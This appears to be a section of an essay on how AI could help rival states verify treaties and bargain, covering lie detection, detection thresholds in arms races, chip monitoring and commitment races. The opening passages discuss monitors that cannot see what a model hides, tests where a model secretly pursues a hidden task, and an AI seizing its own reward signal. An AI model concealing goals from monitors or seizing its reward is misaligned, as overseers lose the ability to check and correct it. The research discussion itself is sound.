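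The opening talk at the FAR.AI workshop argued that a monitor that sees only a model's outputs must be at least as capable as the model it checks, and cannot access knowledge that the model does not reveal. Cross-examination partly addresses this problem by making the stronger model produce evidence, but this works only if the evidence exists. For example, A's model could prove that a program does what A claims, but could hardly prove that A has no other program elsewhere. B would also need to know that the model answering its questions is the one A uses.

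Workshop participants gave their highest rating to a similar test, in which one team trains a model to carry out a secret task and another, which may interrogate the model, tries to catch it. They also liked asking a suspect model about its motives and applying a lie detector to its answers. Both were proposals for experiments, not evidence that the methods work. Shulman hopes only that cross-examination would narrow the gap between the two sides, perhaps enough to settle some critical questions.

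### Lie detection for people

Bostrom and Shulman extend their prediction about inspecting motives to humans, "using biotech and other means", but do not say what these means are. Elsewhere in the list they predict neurological technologies that could control human motivation in fine detail, and count the "stable adoption of promises and commitments" among the possible benefits. Such technologies might be used to change a minister's motives to fit a treaty, which goes much further than checking whether she is lying.

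When Shulman and Patel discussed deception, Patel brought up a person wired to a lie detector as an analogy for training an AI. Shulman answered that polygraphs pick up physical signs that people can control, for example by biting their lip, and went back to AI. He did not propose lie detectors for leaders or treaty inspectors. In 2024, however, he told 80,000 Hours that AI could help work out the intentions of foreign leaders and separate truth from lies in what politicians say. An AI could do that by comparing speeches with budgets and troop movements, without testing anybody.

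The polygraph records signs such as breathing, sweating and blood pressure while a person answers questions. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a panel of the US National Research Council concluded that, for people untrained in beating the test, polygraph tests about a specific incident can separate lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection". The panel thought the polygraph too inaccurate for government agencies to rely on when screening their employees. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while spying for Moscow.

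People are poor at detecting lies without instruments. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined studies of more than 24,000 people and found that they correctly told lies from truths 54 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. AI has done somewhat better. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (2024), von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues trained a language model on true and false statements people had written about their weekend plans, and it was right 67 percent of the time. A foreign ministry's prepared statements would probably be harder to judge, since experts draft them and researchers have few examples they know to be lies.

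Even a much better detector would raise many false alarms. Suppose A's officials make 1,000 statements about the treaty, 5 percent of them are lies, and a detector is right 90 percent of the time on both lies and truths. It catches 45 of the 50 lies, but also flags 95 of the 950 true statements. Only 45 of its 140 alarms, or about 32 percent, are correct. At 67 percent accuracy, only about 10 percent of alarms would be correct.

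A second test would help if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. Two alarms from the 90 percent detector would then raise the chance of a lie to 81 percent. But an official who fails the first test because she is nervous will probably be nervous during the second.

The detector is more useful when B already has reason for suspicion. If satellite photographs have led B to put the chance that the minister is lying at 50 percent, an alarm raises it to 90 percent. B might therefore do better to test a few answers about a particular warehouse than to screen everything A's diplomats say. False accusations could also damage the treaty. In the experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, people were normally reluctant to accuse others of lying, but those who chose to consult the algorithm tended to make the accusation when it classified a statement as a lie.

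### Limits of a perfect lie detector

In April 1961, US ambassador Adlai Stevenson told the United Nations that defectors from Cuba's air force had bombed Cuban airfields. The CIA had organised the raid, but Stevenson believed its cover story, so he would have passed even a perfect lie detector test. A state that knew its negotiators would be tested could send people who knew nothing about its weapons programme. The other state could ask to test the officials who run the programme, but it would have to rely on the first state to identify them.

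With a lie detector, B could learn what A's leaders intend today, but even sincere leaders can change their minds, and Fearon's commitment problem is about what they will do once they are stronger. Altering their motives might address this, if someone could do it safely and they consented, but it would not bind a successor who never promised anything.

Rulers might find lie detectors more useful than treaty partners would. A treaty partner has to worry about false accusations, but a dictator can dismiss everyone who fails a loyalty test, even if most of them are innocent. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that a ruling party might require officials to score well on an AI-designed loyalty index, and that successors chosen or shaped in this way could lose touch with reality. He also attributed the Soviet collapse to the rise of Mikhail Gorbachev, who thought the system was terrible in many ways and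 would not use violence to hold the country together. A reliable loyalty test might have ended Gorbachev's career long before he became leader.

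## Arms races, bargaining and threats

However good its inspectors and lie detectors are, B will never be certain that A is keeping an agreement, but it may not need to be. Detection only has to be likely enough that cheating isn't worth the risk, and the more A would gain by cheating successfully, the more likely detection has to be.

### How detection changes a race

Suppose states A and B are deciding whether to hold back from building more powerful AI. To use invented numbers, each gets 10 if both hold back and 4 if both race. A state that races in secret gets 12, unless the other finds out in time, in which case both race and each gets 4. If *q* is the chance of detection, cheating is worth 12 − 8*q* on average. This beats 10 only when *q* is below 25 percent, so even inspectors who miss 70 percent of cheating could deter both sides.

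Now suppose that a side that cheats undetected could dominate the other for good, and values this at 40. Cheating is worth 40 − 36*q*, where *q* is the chance of detection, so that chance must reach about 83 percent for restraint to be as good as cheating. In general, the chance needed is (*T* − *C*)/(*T* − *R*), where *T* is the value of cheating undetected, *C* is the value of mutual restraint and *R* is the value of a race.

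Shulman told Patel that AI could expand industry and military production so quickly that a major power left out of the expansion would be helpless against one that had gone through it.

### When to slow down

Shulman thinks the most dangerous period will begin around the time AI can automate AI research, when several years of progress might happen in a few months. He sees no reason other than competition to go through this period so quickly. He told Patel that taking one, two or three years instead would clearly be worthwhile if it averted a 10 percent risk of disaster. People would have more time to check the security of AI systems and find out who really controlled the weapons.

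Shulman is much less keen on pausing early. He told 80,000 Hours that he would side with those who signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI but not an earlier letter calling for a six-month pause. He argued that six months matter more when AI is powerful and changing fast, and that politicians will be more willing to act once they can see what it does. An early voluntary pause might also use up the willingness to pause later. If only the most worried companies or countries stopped, the least worried would gain ground. He said he might think differently about a binding agreement that all the great powers supported.

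This leaves governments relying on clear evidence arriving in time. Shulman thinks such evidence makes each side's restraint more believable and more worthwhile, but people have to be able to produce it. Although researchers can't safely give an AI a real opportunity to take over just to see what happens, Shulman hopes that smaller experiments, such as letting an AI seize control of its own reward signal, will settle some of the uncertainty.

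Successful precautions could also undermine cooperation. Shulman worries that once they have reduced the apparent risk to 1 percent or 0.1 percent, people will round it to zero and go ahead. Even a government that did not round would have only a tenth as much reason to wait at 1 percent as at 10 percent. But the time gained could let rivals set up ways to watch each other and respond to small breaches, which makes cooperation easier than in a single all-or-nothing choice.

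In the 2024 interview, Shulman suggested that an international deal to regulate the pace of progress might be best. His second choice was a race between large international blocs with a clear leader, which could spend six or twelve months on safety instead of two. He thought a very close race between companies might be the worst. In Fearon's model, a clear and growing lead is what makes the weaker side attack, so the second option is less attractive to whichever bloc is behind.

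### Inspection and military secrets

If inspection can make cheating unprofitable, it is odd that rivals so seldom agree to it. Coe and Vaynman point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that fear of cheating can't be the whole explanation, because a state could let the other side inspect it. They argue that rivals refuse because inspectors who see enough to verify an agreement may also learn how to win a war.

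In their model, B might arm in secret while A watches with spies and satellites. Without inspections, a deal can keep B honest if

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*.

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret arms effort succeeds in a given period, *τ* is the chance that A detects an effort that has not yet succeeded, and *k* is the cost of the effort. *S* is the largest reward A can offer B for complying. *G* is how much better off B would be with the new weapons than under punishment, and *δ* discounts the future, as in Fearon's model. The left side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what B can expect to gain.

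Inspectors raise *τ*, which helps. But if they also learn where B's forces are weak, A can expect to gain more from attacking and may break the deal to do so. Sometimes any inspection thorough enough to deter B would also reveal enough to make B unsafe.

Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three periods that account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it was not hiding weapons, because it believed the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France would not accept broad limits without inspections. The great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each superpower could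 monitor from outside.

The trade-off may not be the only obstacle. New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), describes how uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible.

Bostrom and Shulman's AI inspector looks like an excellent solution to this problem. Since A would get only a verdict, inspection would raise *τ* without telling A how to attack. Iraq might have accepted such an inspector, but only if it believed that the machine, which its enemies would probably have helped to build, had no backdoor and would erase what it had learned.

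For Britain, the verdict itself could be the secret, because its enemies would learn that it was weak if the inspector confirmed that it had fewer than 1,000 aircraft. Short answers can also reveal a lot when combined, since twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one possibility among a million. If A could choose which base the inspector visited and what it asked there, A could gradually map B's forces, so the treaty would have to limit the questions as well as the answers. An AI inspector could make more agreements possible, especially where the rule is narrow and the verdict reveals little, but some of the trade-off would remain.

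### Counting chips and data centres

Some of the checking does not require trusting an AI. Training advanced AI takes large numbers of specialised chips, which people can count. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers how the United States and China might do this. The report comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies dangers from AI.

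Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. This could start immediately if governments allowed it. New chips could instead show roughly where they are by exchanging signals with servers in known places, since a distant chip takes longer to reply. That would reveal less about each site, but anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location. Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the few factories that make them, because they think secret data centres may be hard to find.

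Inspectors can know where the chips are without knowing what they are used for. A data centre could keep a record of its work and let inspectors rerun some of it at a site that both sides trust. If the record accounts for nearly all the available computing time, too little remains for a large secret training run. Inspectors could also restrict the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast internal connections but only a slow link to the outside. It could still answer users' questions, because sending text requires little bandwidth, but it could not efficiently join other groups to train a large model.

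These methods suit the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, since a chip count or a slow cable exposes less than access to the software would. They also have serious weaknesses. Developers are learning to spread training across many sites, so inspectors may have to watch fairly small ones. Better algorithms let a cheater do more with the same chips, and a limit on training does little to restrict what a state does with a model it already has. Scher and Thiergart still think that verifying many agreements is probably feasible with enough political will, and that physical access can often replace missing technology. But most of their methods need years of research first, so governments that follow Shulman's advice to pause late would have to start preparing well before the pause.

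Diplomacy has not visibly reached this stage. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). "Super intelligence" here is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. In statements quoted by ChinaTechNews.com in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits in November and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), they will also speed up work on military crisis communications. Such channels may prevent misunderstandings, but they do not let either side check what the other is building, and the quoted statements do not mention verification.

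### How long a pause can last

Monitoring that works at the start of a pause may not be enough later. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower learns partly from the leader's work, but has less to learn from it as the gap closes, so it would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. During an agreed pause neither side improves its AI, but both keep adding chips, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later therefore runs faster. It would catch up in 8.6 months if it began one year into the pause and in 5.7 months if it began after two, although the visible gap between the two sides would not have changed.

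If monitors discover secret programmes at an average rate of *m* per month, their chance of finding one within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). Gan assigns each side a payoff of 2.5 for mutual restraint, 1 for a race and 3.2 for undetected cheating. By the formula in the opening illustration, a detection chance of about 32 percent is enough to deter cheating. Maintaining that chance takes roughly twice as much monitoring two years into the pause as at the beginning. Neither side will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement, and at the cost Gan assumes, the required spending reaches this limit at month 18.9.

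The agreement lasts until month 25.5 if both sides also commit to the same safety research and verify it. Halving the cost of monitoring instead would extend it to month 31.8, by which point too little of the planned 36-month pause would remain for a cheater to catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could not start.

Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. The model leaves out false alarms and the loss of military secrets through monitoring. It also treats being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat, although in the model the leader could still restart on schedule and reach the most advanced AI first. A 32 percent chance of detection might deter a government that calculates as the model assumes. But a government that is reckless, or that values winning more than its rival thought, might cheat anyway, and it would have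 a 68 percent chance of success.

When rivals are closer, there is less time before the follower catches up. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement could begin at Gan's standard monitoring cost. This supports Shulman's dislike of close races, but it also means that a treaty may be hardest to sustain between the rivals who need one most.

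The agreement can also fail if the danger is too high or too low. The main example assumes that governments see a 40 percent chance of catastrophe in a race. When Gan raises this to 80 percent, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than race, so its threat to restart is empty. Safety research makes the threat believable after about six months, and the agreement works from month 6.1 to 10.4. At 28 percent the threat is believable from the start, but restraint is worth so little more than racing that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1. Shulman's worry about falling risk may therefore apply well before the risk falls to 1 percent.

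### Reassuring the side that is behind

Even if the leader keeps its lead, the follower may fear how the leader will use it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use overwhelming AI-based power to threaten their survival. They adapt Fearon's later work on signalling. In their games, the stronger state is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It sends a signal, and the weaker state then decides whether to attack immediately. If the weaker state does not attack, the stronger state becomes dominant and chooses whether to exploit its dominance.

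Making a sacrifice to show restraint does not help, because an aggressive state would make the same sacrifice. It has even more reason than a restrained state to avoid being attacked before it becomes dominant. A penalty for breaking the promise can work, but only if it is at least as large as the gain from domination. Ordinary political penalties are probably too small. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, and a dominant country might no longer need a good reputation abroad.

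Patell and Guest therefore consider more drastic measures. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. But a country with powerful AI might soon be rich enough to accept losing the chips or strong enough to take them back. The United States could also build weapons that fire only in response to aggression. These would have to make up a large part of its arsenal, and each side would have an incentive to argue for triggers that it secretly knew how to fool. A weapon that shuts down outside a certain area would be easier to check.

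They conclude that restraint would be hard to prove to a rival that felt sure the United States would become dominant and abuse its position. A less certain rival would need less reassurance. Suppose the weaker state would lose 20 units of value from war now and 100 from domination later. It attacks if it thinks the chance of domination is above 20 percent, so measures that reduced its estimate from 30 to 15 percent would prevent the war without proving restraint. Reducing the estimate seems a more reasonable goal than a perfect guarantee, and several weak measures together might achieve it.

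### Enforcement does not settle the terms

Even with a perfect treaty bot, A and B would have to choose what it should enforce. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to a deal before it is useful to ask how to enforce it. It credits the economist Thomas Schelling with identifying the underlying trade-off between the gains the two sides can share and each side's desire for the best terms.

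In the example from Fearon's model, a treaty bot would let the rising state promise the weaker state the 40 it needs to refrain from attacking. But war today would also leave the rising state with only 40, so the weaker state could now threaten to attack unless the rising state binds itself to hand over 60. Without the bot, demanding such a promise would be pointless. Patell and Guest similarly worry that if the United States could make binding promises about AI, rivals might try to coerce it into making unreasonable ones.

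Bostrom and Shulman suggest that AI might still help with part of the bargaining by correcting nationalistic rivals' overestimates of their own strength, which can lead them into a war where both lose more than they expected. If each side would lose 10 by fighting over a prize worth 100, and both think they have a 65 percent chance of winning, each values war at 55. No division of the prize can then satisfy them both. If AI advisers persuade both that the chance is closer to 55 percent, each values war at 45, and a deal becomes possible.

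Leaders would have to want this advice. Bostrom and Shulman note that leaders may exaggerate their strength because of domestic politics, or because sincere overconfidence shows that they are committed to fighting. Better forecasts could also do harm, because a state that had not noticed its own decline might learn from its AI that it should attack now.

Two sides can fail to agree even when neither has made a mistake. Bostrom and Shulman accept that threats and extortion may be a side's best strategy, sometimes with disastrous results. They hope that AI could make commitments credible and so discourage "hardball" tactics that leave everyone worse off, but they do not explain how. One possibility is that one side could build an AI that never gives in to threats, so that the other would gain nothing by making them.

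A could use the same technology to make its threats credible. Suppose that A and B are dividing a prize worth 100 and that war would leave each with 40. Each can secretly instruct an AI to demand 55 and go to war if it gets less. If neither does this, they split the prize equally. If only A does, B gives in because it prefers 45 to war. If both do, their demands add up to 110 and they fight. In one equilibrium, each side gives the instruction half the time, so war breaks out in a quarter of cases and each gets 47.5 on average, less than the 50 it would get without the technology. If the demand is 59 instead, each gives the instruction 90 percent of the time and they fight in 81 percent of cases.

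The two sides can avoid war here if one can show that it committed first, because the other will then give way. But this gives both sides a reason to commit quickly, perhaps before they understand what they are committing to. Making AI systems easier to inspect could speed up this race to commit, since a commitment wins concessions only if the other side can see it. Likewise, B's refusal to give in to threats deters A only if A learns of it before A's AI is committed to carrying out the threat.

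Lewis Hammond and colleagues give this danger more weight in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). They agree that AI agents may miss out on good deals if they cannot make credible commitments. But they warn that agents could also use such commitments for extortion, and that a rigid commitment can do great harm if it was a mistake.

A and B could try to agree, before talks begin, that neither will let an AI make a demand it cannot withdraw. They would have to inspect each other's systems to enforce this, and do so early, while neither knows which of them would win a race to commit.
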